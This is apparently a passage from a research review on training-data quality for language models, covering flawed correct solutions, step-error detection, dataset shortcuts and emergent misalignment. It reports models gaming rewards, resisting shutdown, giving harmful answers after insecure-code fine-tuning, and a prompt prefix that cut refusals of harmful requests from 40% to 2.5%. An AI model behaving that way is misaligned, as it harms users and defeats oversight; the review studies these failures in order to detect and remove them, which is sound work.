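Correct solutions can also pass on a way of working that isn't wrong at any particular step. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compares long solutions that two strong open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, wrote for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. A program removed every solution with a wrong final answer from both sets, but nothing checked the steps.

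The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on each set. The DeepSeek solutions were easier to fit: training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the other solutions. Yet the models trained on them had lower average scores across five mathematics tests. Three models were about 5 points behind, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.5%, compared with 50.5% when trained on the other solutions. Longer training and a higher limit on answer length didn't close the gap.

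The DeepSeek solutions had a low average loss partly because they contained more routine text, such as simple sums, which a model predicts almost perfectly. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus", the losses after training were much closer, at about 1.5 and 1.8. This complicates the idea that easy-to-fit solutions make better training data.

The two sets also differed in how often the reasoning changed direction. Another language model labelled the steps in 100 solutions from each set. New ideas made up 33.3% of the steps in the DeepSeek solutions and 22.5% in the gpt-oss solutions. A step that proposed an idea was followed by another proposal 53% of the time in the DeepSeek solutions and 34% of the time in the gpt-oss solutions. Qwen3-8B copied DeepSeek's habit of changing direction. When the researchers deleted a random tenth of the steps and repeated the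 training, the gpt-oss solutions became much less useful for training. The DeepSeek solutions became only slightly less useful and gave better results on some tests, apparently because many of their steps were unnecessary.

To test whether the branching itself did harm, the researchers ranked the DeepSeek solutions by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Keeping only the half with the fewest such steps raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 from 54.0% to 59.1%, while keeping the half with the most lowered it to 52.3%. Removing the tenth of the solutions that branched the most raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BeyondAIME, a harder test, from 27.5% to 33.0% when answers could run to 96,000 tokens. These gains of 5.1 and 5.5 points are the largest the researchers found. Averaged over all five tests, filtering by these words raised accuracy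 by 0.8 to 3.6 points.

Length doesn't explain the gains, because removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered the average by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Difficulty might explain them, because hard problems may call for more changes of direction. In that case, the filter removes hard problems along with the habit. A second filter partly addresses this objection by removing solutions in which DeepSeek took many more steps than gpt-oss did on the same problem. Dropping the top tenth gained 1.5 to 3.0 points on average.

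In these experiments, a habit that accompanied only correct answers in the training data lowered the accuracy of models that copied it. Unlike the 200-dollar claim, trying another idea can be sound, and DeepSeek-R1 itself solves hard problems this way. The harm seems to come from smaller models proposing ideas without following them through. As far as these filters can measure, branching accounts for only part of the difference between the two sets. The best filter raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%, but the model reached 62.7% with the gpt-oss solutions.

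## How can a bad step inside a correct solution be found?

A person can find the false 200-dollar claim in the wallet solution, but an outcome verifier can't. *StepWiser* (2025) describes paying people to label every step as generally infeasible for large, varied datasets. Researchers have automated the search by measuring how a step changes the chance of success, having another model check the reasoning, or comparing the solution with other solutions to the same problem.

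### Measuring a step's effect with rollouts

Setlur and colleagues cut a solution off after a given step and have a model finish it several times, with enough randomness that the endings differ. Each finished attempt is a *rollout*. The share of rollouts that reach the correct answer estimates the step's *Q-value*, which is the chance of success if the solution continues from that step:

$$Q(y_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y_1,\dots,y_i,\,y'_{i+1},\dots,y'_L)\,\big] \approx \frac{\text{correct rollouts}}{\text{all rollouts}}$$

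Here y₁ to yᵢ are the steps up to the cut, the steps marked with a prime are the new ones that the model samples, and r is the verifier's score of 1 or 0. The *advantage* of a step is the change in Q-value when the solution adds it:

$$A(y_i) = Q(y_i) - Q(y_{i-1})$$

For the first step, the baseline is the success rate from the problem alone. The invented numbers below show how this would work for the wallet solution.

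| Latest step | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (problem only) | 0.70 | |
| The grandparents gave 30 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Betty received 45 in all | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| The total she needs is 100 × 2 = 200 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| The total she needs is 100 / 2 = 50 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| She still needs 50 − 45 = 5 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

After the false claim, many rollouts would subtract 45 from 200 and answer 155, so the Q-value halves. It recovers when the solution states the correct total.

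A few rollouts give only a rough estimate. With five, the standard error of the 0.40 is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5), or about 0.22, and the standard error of the advantage is about 0.28. About one time in seven, the drop would not show because the five rollouts after the bad step would do at least as well as the five before it. A hundred rollouts per cut would reduce the standard error of the advantage to about 0.06. But even this short solution needs five cuts (at the start and after each of the first four steps), so the total would rise from 25 rollouts to 500.

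*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with fewer rollouts. It first runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them is correct, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. This suits a solution with a wrong answer, where the chance that a rollout succeeds falls and stays low. In a flawed positive, that chance falls and then recovers, so a search that samples only a few places can miss the dip.

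Setlur and colleagues calculated the advantage of each step in correct solutions from their fine-tuned model and shaded the steps accordingly, which made the 200-dollar sentence stand out. They show more examples from GSM8K and MATH, and report that the steps with the lowest advantages were either wrong or irrelevant. In one, a solution about pizza ingredients reaches the correct total of 34 and then gives the amount of salt as 21.33 cups, a figure it never uses. But they chose these examples by hand and don't report how many bad steps the method caught or how many sound steps it wrongly flagged, so its accuracy is unknown.

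Another of their examples contains an error that they don't mention. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 1AB3 has. The solution counts 16, including three leading zeros, but the correct answer is 13. The solution presumably passed the verifier because the strong model's reference answer was wrong too. If so, rollouts that repeated the mistake would count as successes, and the estimates could not reveal it.

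### Wrong steps and unhelpful steps

A step's advantage doesn't show whether the step is true. *SCAN* (2025) points out that rollouts estimate the finishing model's chance of success, which depends partly on that model's own mistakes. The finishing model can also repair an error, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) notes. A model that always ignored the 200 dollars would succeed as often after the claim as before it, so the false claim would get an advantage of zero.

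A true step can also get a negative advantage. Suppose the wallet solution included the correct statement that the family's gifts cover 45% of the price. This could lead a model to subtract 45% of $50 instead of $45. Rollouts would reveal that the statement is harmful, which a reader checking for errors would miss.

Which result is more useful depends on the goal. Raising accuracy on the training problems requires finding the steps that lower it, even if those steps are correct. If the goal is sound reasoning, false steps matter even when they do no harm on the current problem, because the model may repeat them on problems where they do.

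Whether a bad step is found also depends on the rule for turning rollouts into labels. A common rule accepts a step if at least one rollout succeeds. With a Q-value of 0.40 and five rollouts, the 200-dollar claim would pass 92% of the time. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework* instead divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the problem alone, and sets the cut-off by comparison with human experts' labels. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57, so a cut-off of 0.6 would reject the claim.

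### Asking another model to check the steps

A judge model reads the whole solution and marks any wrong steps. It can catch false statements that didn't affect the answer. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model identified two south poles facing each other, described them as attracting, and still chose the correct option. ContextRL's review step gave the solution a negative score.

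*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the approaches indirectly, by training error-finding models on step labels from different sources. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, the model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples did best. The model trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a judge model came second, and the one trained on labels from rollouts came last despite having the largest training set.

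A judge also needs a standard for how serious a flaw must be to make a step count as bad. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) has GPT-4o rate each step as good, neutral or bad, where a neutral step has minor flaws or gaps. Neutral steps then count as correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong, so the check is most lenient on flawed solutions with correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) separates flaws that the answer depends on from flaws that it doesn't. The wallet solution would belong in the second, milder category. Two judge models using this scheme agreed on 228 of 239 correct solutions, though they may have overlooked the same errors.

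Judges are worse at spotting redundant or circular steps than logically unsound ones. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on solutions into which other researchers had inserted errors. The models caught 68% to 72% of the unsound steps but only 39% to 65% of the redundant or circular ones. Telling them the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. All four were small or fast models, so larger ones might do better.

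### How common flawed positives are

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a judge to study flawed positives in reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly attempts problems and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The judge, an open 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct solutions from three models of different sizes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed at about 30%.

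On a test set of correct solutions with known flaws, Qwen3-32B flagged 90.8% of the flawed ones, and 85.1% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. If both rates also held during training, a flagged share of 30% would mean a true share of about 28%. Smaller judges were often too strict. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but almost a third of all the solutions it flagged were sound, often flagged for trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

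Some flaws are much more serious than the one in the wallet solution. In one competition problem, Alice chooses a set of positive whole numbers, and Bob lists every set whose largest member is one of Alice's numbers. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers. Her numbers are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, so the correct answer is 55. The model used a wrong formula, tried the numbers 1 to 10, found that they didn't give 2,024, and answered with their sum anyway, which is also 55.

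### Why flawed positives can help early in training

Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives are useful at first. They grouped problems by how often a model solved them and found that flawed positives were most common on problems it rarely solved. If training rewarded only sound solutions, the model would have few successes to learn from on those problems. Once it can also produce sound solutions, rewarding both kinds equally doesn't favour the sound ones.

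A trial run fits this account. When Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with ordinary rewards. Their final method is less severe. It sets the reward for each solution as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer, no flaw found} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{correct answer, flaw found} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

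with λ normally set to 1, so that a flawed positive gets 0. What matters in training is how a solution's reward compares with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose that, early on, one of eight attempts is sound, two are flawed positives and five are wrong. The average is −0.5, so the flawed positives are above it and become more likely. Later, with five sound attempts, two flawed positives and one wrong answer, the average is +0.5, and the flawed positives become less likely. The change comes when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones.

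Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every attempt during training, so Ding and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to replace it. They had Qwen3-32B check each of a large set of correct solutions three times for its first error, and kept only the solutions where all three results agreed. They rewarded the small judge for a correct verdict and, if the solution was flawed, subtracted a penalty for pointing to the wrong step. In the wallet solution the error is in the third of five steps, so a judge that chose the fifth would lose two-fifths of a point. Without this penalty, the judge could earn full reward for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason, which is the same fault it was trained to detect in solutions. The trained judge caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, and 87.5% of those it flagged were flawed. Both figures are slightly better than Qwen3-32B's.

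### What the changed reward achieved

With the new reward, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 54.8% on six tests of mathematics, science and programming, compared with 51.0% under ordinary rewards. The judge added less than 20% to the training time. The share of correct solutions with flaws also fell, though only slightly on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where answers are easier to guess.

| Test | Flawed share, ordinary reward | Flawed share, changed reward |
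|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-32B made these measurements, and the judge used in training had learned from Qwen3-32B. The trained model may therefore have partly learned to write solutions that this kind of judge accepts. A human check of 60 correct solutions from each model also found fewer flawed solutions under the changed rewards (9, compared with 15 under ordinary rewards), but the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

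Other results raise doubts about how long flawed positives stay useful. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with no penalty, 36.8 with the standard penalty, and 39.6 when the penalty took effect earlier, once there were half as many sound solutions as wrong ones. Any early benefit from flawed positives therefore seems to fade well before sound solutions are in the majority.

Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was sure of and skip the rest, which produced the kind of unexplained jump that the judge was supposed to prevent. Long attempts that make a mistake and then fix it are harder to classify. Ding and colleagues regard them as a kind of flawed positive once the model can solve the problem directly, and their method shortened the model's solutions. On harder problems, though, a model may need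 to notice and correct its errors.

### Keeping the steps that several solutions share

Ling and colleagues look for bad steps by comparing five sampled solutions to the same problem, without using a correct answer or a trained judge. They assume that sound steps recur in several solutions, while bad steps tend to appear in only one. They first remove steps that contain unusually few common words, defined as words that occur in at least 30% of all the steps. The model then graphs which steps depend on which in each solution. Each dependency gets a weight between 0 and 1, based mostly on the model's stated confidence in it. The researchers average each dependency's weight over the five solutions, counting it as 0 where it is missing, and remove the dependency if its average is below 0.3. A dependency that appears in only one solution can average at most 0.2, so it is always removed. Finally,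 the model writes a new solution from what is left.

Ling and colleagues tested this method with two models on four datasets, two of logic problems and two of competition mathematics. The method was more accurate than all twelve alternatives in seven of the eight combinations, and its lead over the best alternative was statistically significant in five. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, GPT-5.4-nano reached 63.2% with the method, compared with 57.6% for a majority vote among ten answers.

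Comparing solutions may explain only part of this gain. When the researchers ran the method on a single solution, leaving nothing to compare, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 6.1 points in seven of the eight combinations and rose slightly in the other. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on OlympiadBench, the method scored 73.8% with one solution and 75.6% with five, while the best alternative scored 65.8%. Most of the improvement over that alternative must come from restructuring and rewriting the solution.

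The filters also remove correct steps. The word filter removed 4% to 11% of the steps, and the graph filter removed 35% to 70% of the rest. Ling and colleagues didn't check how many of these steps were wrong, but they believe that most steps in the original solutions were correct, so many of the removed ones must have been correct too. This matters little when the aim is to write a short, clean solution, but it would be a serious problem if a developer treated every removed step as an error and trained a model to avoid it.

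### Cost, labels and blind spots

Ling and colleagues print two solutions that show how the methods can disagree. In one, the task is to decide whether a ship, the TS Leda, was not Norwegian. One of the given facts is that it was Norwegian, which settles the question. But the solution first includes an invalid inference, that the Leda must have steam turbines because *some* quiet, seaworthy ships do. A judge should catch this error. Rollouts might not, because the fact about Norway still leads to the right answer. The consensus filter would drop the inference if, as Ling and colleagues say, the other solutions don't contain it.

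The other solution looks for the largest two-digit number that meets several conditions on prime numbers. It works out constraints that leave only a handful of candidates, then tries the numbers one by one from 99 downwards without using these constraints. All its arithmetic is correct, so a judge that looks only for false statements would accept it. The consensus filter is likely to remove the 19 redundant steps.

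| Method | Work required | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 25 continuations for a five-step solution, at five per cut | The correct final answer | False steps that don't change the chance of success |
| Judge model | One reading, with about 3,000 tokens of output for Ding and colleagues | A strong model, or a small one trained on labelled errors | Redundant steps, and errors the judge would make itself |
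| Comparing solutions | About 18 model calls per problem | Several solutions, but no labels | Errors that most of the solutions share |

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) instead scores each training example by estimating how much it contributes to what the model learns. One correct solution with a negative score gives the number of pages a reader covered in an hour as 60 − 90 = −30, then drops the minus sign and divides by 30. The score applies to the whole solution, so someone still has to find the bad step.

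A habit that works on all the training problems, such as always subtracting the discount, can pass all of these checks. Rollouts will give the resulting step a high value, a judge will find nothing wrong with it, and every sampled solution will contain it. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify an error that most solutions share. Such amplification is more likely after a model is trained repeatedly on its own solutions, which made solutions less varied in Wu, Li and Liu's experiments.

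## How are shortcuts that run through a whole dataset found and removed?

A layout, tone of voice or stock phrase that all the solutions share is as hard to spot in any single solution as the habit of always subtracting the discount. Researchers have looked for such features in the trained model's behaviour, in patterns across the whole dataset, and in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. To remove them, they have edited the data, reworded the prompts or restricted the training. None of these remedies needs wrong solutions, so training on wrong solutions has to work better than they do to be worthwhile.

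### What people miss when they read the data

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can predict what a model will learn from a dataset by reading it carefully. An automated search found 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses, that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. The side effects include recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model reached 86% on the same datasets. The search favoured side effects that are hard to predict, so people may do better on ordinary data.

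### Finding odd behaviour and tracing it to the data

Murray and colleagues studied a case of this kind in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. About 11,000 of the training prompts teach the model to contradict users who are wrong. Around 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correctly deny the claim. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The set contains too few questions of the same form about real inventions, so the form of the question predicts a denial as well as the facts do.

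Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find such behaviour. It starts from a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt features, such as "is in Russian". In each round, it selects up to five features at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that combines them. The model under test answers about 360 of these prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault. SURF then gives more weight in the next round to features from the prompts whose answers scored highest. After 5 to 15 rounds, the search has usually settled on the kinds of prompt that trigger the fault.

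SURF needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The search produced 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its prompts, Opus 4.5 on 9% and Tülu 3 on 85%. Because SURF searches for failures, these figures don't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. Rewriting each prompt in 20 ways lowered the failure rates only slightly, so the failures didn't depend much on the exact wording.

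A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. First, a language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF sorts the prompt features into 25,000 groups by similarity. When someone enters a bad answer, one judge model lists ten of its features without being told what the fault is, and another picks the three most responsible for it. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data and counts the prompt features that occur with them. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

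Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used formal language. TURF found very formal vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

The count doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the data overall, so a feature that occurs everywhere could look like a trigger. Murray and colleagues therefore checked the invention case by retraining models on different mixtures. The models rejected true claims less often when the mixture had fewer examples that rejected false claims, or more examples that accepted true ones. Every model still rejected over 90% of false claims, so the intended behavior remained. Dropping the rest of the contradiction dataset reduced the rejection of true claims further, so examples in other formats had contributed to it.

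The added counterexamples were all correct responses. Deleting examples is simpler, and it also helped with the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that kept changing direction. But it also removes anything else the model could have learned from those examples. Both remedies require knowing which feature to balance.

### Shared habits in mathematics solutions

Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". This sentence appears in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with parts numbered 1 and 2. Models trained on the same solutions without the sentence never wrote it. When Murray and colleagues mixed solutions with and without the sentence, how often the model used it varied with the proportion of solutions that contained it. The sentence doesn't affect accuracy, so an outcome verifier would never filter it out.

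Another habit does affect accuracy. One mathematics dataset makes up about 7% of Tülu 3's training examples. In it, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. 65% of its responses use the Python library sympy for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the program's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to problems without changing their content, the model used sympy 50% more often and solved fewer problems.

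The layout of a question can also be enough to stop a model from reasoning step by step. Tülu 3's training data includes tasks that show a passage under headings such as "Context:" and ask for a one-word reply. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this layout, without asking for short replies, Tülu 3 wrote 70% less on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Results for Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, changed little.

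Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. The sympy habit survived reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, even though the habit lowered accuracy. Murray and colleagues followed three other habits through DPO, which penalises rejected answers, and then reinforcement learning. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but in general they didn't disappear. The DPO pairs weren't chosen to target these habits, so this shows only that penalising wrong or worse answers doesn't automatically remove a habit. Versions of the model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all picked up habits from the same data, so larger size didn't prevent the problem. Putting other exchanges before the question did weaken the invention habit, even when those exchanges rejected false claims. The habit may therefore be rarer in long conversations than in single-question tests.

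### Sentence structure as a cue

The cue in these cases was a phrase or a layout, but a model can also learn to associate a subject with a sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) define a *syntactic template* as a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. They created 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, using a single template for each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models and tested them on five versions of each sentence, and also on sentences that used the template of a different kind of fact. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

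| Version of the sentence | Own template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The model completed the sentence with the expected name 90% of the time even when antonyms had reversed its meaning. It can't only have been remembering that Paris goes with France, because accuracy on the training wording fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the researchers used another subject's template. Nor can it only have been relying on the parts of speech, because random words in the same pattern gave an accuracy of just 0.22. Larger models depended on the template at least as much. With 13 billion parameters, accuracy on the training wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40.

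Real training data rarely ties each subject to one sentence pattern, so Shaib and colleagues also tested models on tasks from an existing instruction dataset. When they substituted synonyms into the instructions for classifying tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 with a task's own templates and 0.48 with others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, they counted a template as a task's own if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording. An instruction that worked once is likely to work again with synonyms, so this selection would produce a gap even if the model had learned no link between syntax and subject. They also don't know whether GPT-4o trained on this dataset. The experiment with the artificial data is therefore stronger evidence.

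Such cues can also weaken safety training. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of a set of harmful requests, but only 2.5% when an instruction from a reasoning dataset was placed before them. Shaib and colleagues, who ran this test, recommend varying the sentence structure within each subject. Yuan and colleagues chose differently worded solutions, which doesn't achieve this because the wording of the problems stays the same.

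### Attention as a warning sign

Even a single token can become a shortcut. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers with *LoRA*, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each of many weight matrices. They inserted one date into each training text of one class. They then put a date into all 25,000 test texts, and the classifier assigned 24,686 of them to that class, compared with 14,003 for a classifier trained on clean data.

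To detect such shortcuts, they measured how widely the model spreads its attention, which determines how much each token influences the model's processing of the text. If token i receives a share aᵢ of the attention, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Attention entropy is high when many tokens share the attention and low when a few receive most of it. In one example, the entropy was about 6.90 for a text with inserted dates and 7.60 for one without, a ratio of 91%. The ratio between the two classes was below 95% in every setting the researchers tried, and they suggest 95% as a threshold for inspecting the data more closely.

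The method compares two groups, so it would miss a feature that every solution contains. Mateos Salles and colleagues also tested only classifiers, not models that write solutions. To remove the shortcuts, they had other language models paraphrase the texts, which lowered the success rate of attempts to steer the classifier from 50.1% to 18.8%. The paraphrases often kept dates and names because they look like content. In a word problem, names and numbers usually are content, so paraphrasing would have to keep them. With preference pairs, a developer can check whether one feature alone predicts the preferred answer, or add ties, as *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes.

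### The curator's intent as a common cause

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, give a causal account of traits that a whole dataset shares. Their main example is a dataset of insecure code, whose creators had asked GPT-4o for programs with hidden vulnerabilities, as if a malicious programmer had written them. The request determined both the task, writing vulnerable code, and a trait, the malicious persona. Models fine-tuned on this code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

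The curator's intent is thus a hidden common cause, like the hazard on the road in the driving example. The task and the persona always occur together in the data, so the data doesn't show which one the model is supposed to learn.

To explain why the persona spreads to other subjects, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the model's response y to a prompt x as an average over possible personas p:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

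In a pretrained model, the probability of each persona depends on the prompt, so a child's question gets an answer in a teacher's voice. Fine-tuning on the insecure code makes the malicious persona more probable for every prompt. Suppose this persona gives a harmful answer half the time, and its probability on cooking questions rises from 0.1% to 10%. The share of cooking answers that are harmful then rises from 0.05% to 5%, even though the training data contains no cooking questions.

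An earlier experiment supports this account. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment when researchers presented it as teaching material, which implied a teacher's persona.

*Inoculation prompting* uses the same idea as a remedy. During training, the developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model learned to write in capitals but still responded in English once the instruction was removed. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

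In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added requests for the unwanted behaviour to training prompts, such as a request for code that passes only the given tests. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the wanted skill. The method requires no wrong solutions beyond those already in the data, but the developer has to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to ask for it.

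### Finding a trait in the weights

GRASP, the method that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose, is meant for traits that nobody has identified. It begins with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune, which changes each of the model's weight matrices by some amount ΔW. Any such change is a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part, called a singular direction, adds one pattern u to the matrix's output in response to one pattern v in its input, with strength σ. The directions are ordered from strongest to weakest, and GRASP treats the first as the suspected trait.

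Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify this choice with three assumptions. They assume the trait is coherent, so that it pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though not always equally hard. They also assume the task is varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. Insecure code, for example, involves many kinds of vulnerability. Finally, they assume the combination of trait and task is improbable under the pretrained model. Improbable text causes larger updates, so the trait's push is then much stronger than the task's average push.

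If a is the average strength of the trait's push, m the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads, they prove that

$$\text{match} \geq 1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}} - \text{sampling noise}$$

where a match of 1 means that the strongest direction is exactly the trait. Suppose the trait's push is five times as strong as the task's, and the task spreads over 25 directions. With a large dataset the noise is negligible, and the match is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 5) = 0.92. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task spreads over only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. More examples reduce only the noise.

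### Blocking the trait during training

GRASP then discards the first fine-tune, keeps the directions it found, and trains the original model again on the same data. At every step it subtracts from the gradient g, the update that would reduce the loss fastest, the part that lies along the suspected trait:

$$g' = g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^\top \rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The angle brackets give the size of the gradient's component in that direction. If the component has size 3 and the rest of the gradient has size 4, the method removes the component of size 3 and updates the model using only the rest.

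Older methods delete a direction from the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes and generates text. This also deletes anything the model learned to represent along that direction before fine-tuning, which it may need for the task. GRASP leaves the pretrained content in place and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it, but it requires a second training run.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on the insecure code, on a set of subtly bad medical advice, and on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned to the political right. They used a 32-billion-parameter model for the code and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the other two datasets. The misalignment figures in the table exclude incoherent answers.

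| Experiment | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers on other subjects | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Vulnerable code written | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | Misaligned answers on other subjects | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Match with the intended style of advice (0 to 5) | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Financial advice | Lean on other political topics (0 = left, 1 = right) | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
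| | Substance of the advice (0 to 5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The clearest result is for code, where misalignment fell from 59.1% to zero with incoherent answers included. The best earlier method, which needs labels for the trait, left misalignment at 0.5%, and the model trained with it wrote vulnerable code 84.8% of the time. GRASP needed an extra pass over the data to come close to ordinary fine-tuning on the task. After two passes each, GRASP scored 86.2% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 93.9%.

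GRASP also did better than a version that blocked a direction found with labelled examples. With that version, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass and 3.3% after two, apparently because the model learned other ways to encode the persona.

The medical result rests on few cases, with misaligned answers falling from roughly 20 out of 800 to 4. The "task" here is also harmful, since the data is meant to teach subtly wrong advice, but the aim was to test whether GRASP could keep what the data teaches while stopping it from spreading. Deleting the same kind of direction from the model's activations as it answered left even fewer misaligned answers (0.3%), but the model then refused 65 of the 800 general questions and its medical score fell to 1.18.

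The Reddit experiment is the only one with text written by people, and its result is the weakest. GRASP removed just over half of the drift to the right. With GRASP, the advice had more substance than after ordinary fine-tuning, but much less than before any fine-tuning. GRASP therefore limited the damage, but the experiment can't show that it preserves improvements from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning produced none here.

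### When the strongest direction is the task

A dominant direction doesn't by itself indicate a spurious trait. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with scrambled word order. In every case, a few strong directions stood out above a long tail of weak ones. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction accounted for about 4% of the update's squared size on each of the three normal datasets and 9% on the scrambled text, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix.

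Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report much higher shares, 60% for the medical data and 63% for the financial data. But their LoRA setup allows at most 16 directions per matrix, which raises the share of each, whereas Altaf trained all the weights. The training method may also matter. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, the strongest direction dominates more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't report a LoRA fine-tune on similar data without the trait, which would be a useful comparison.

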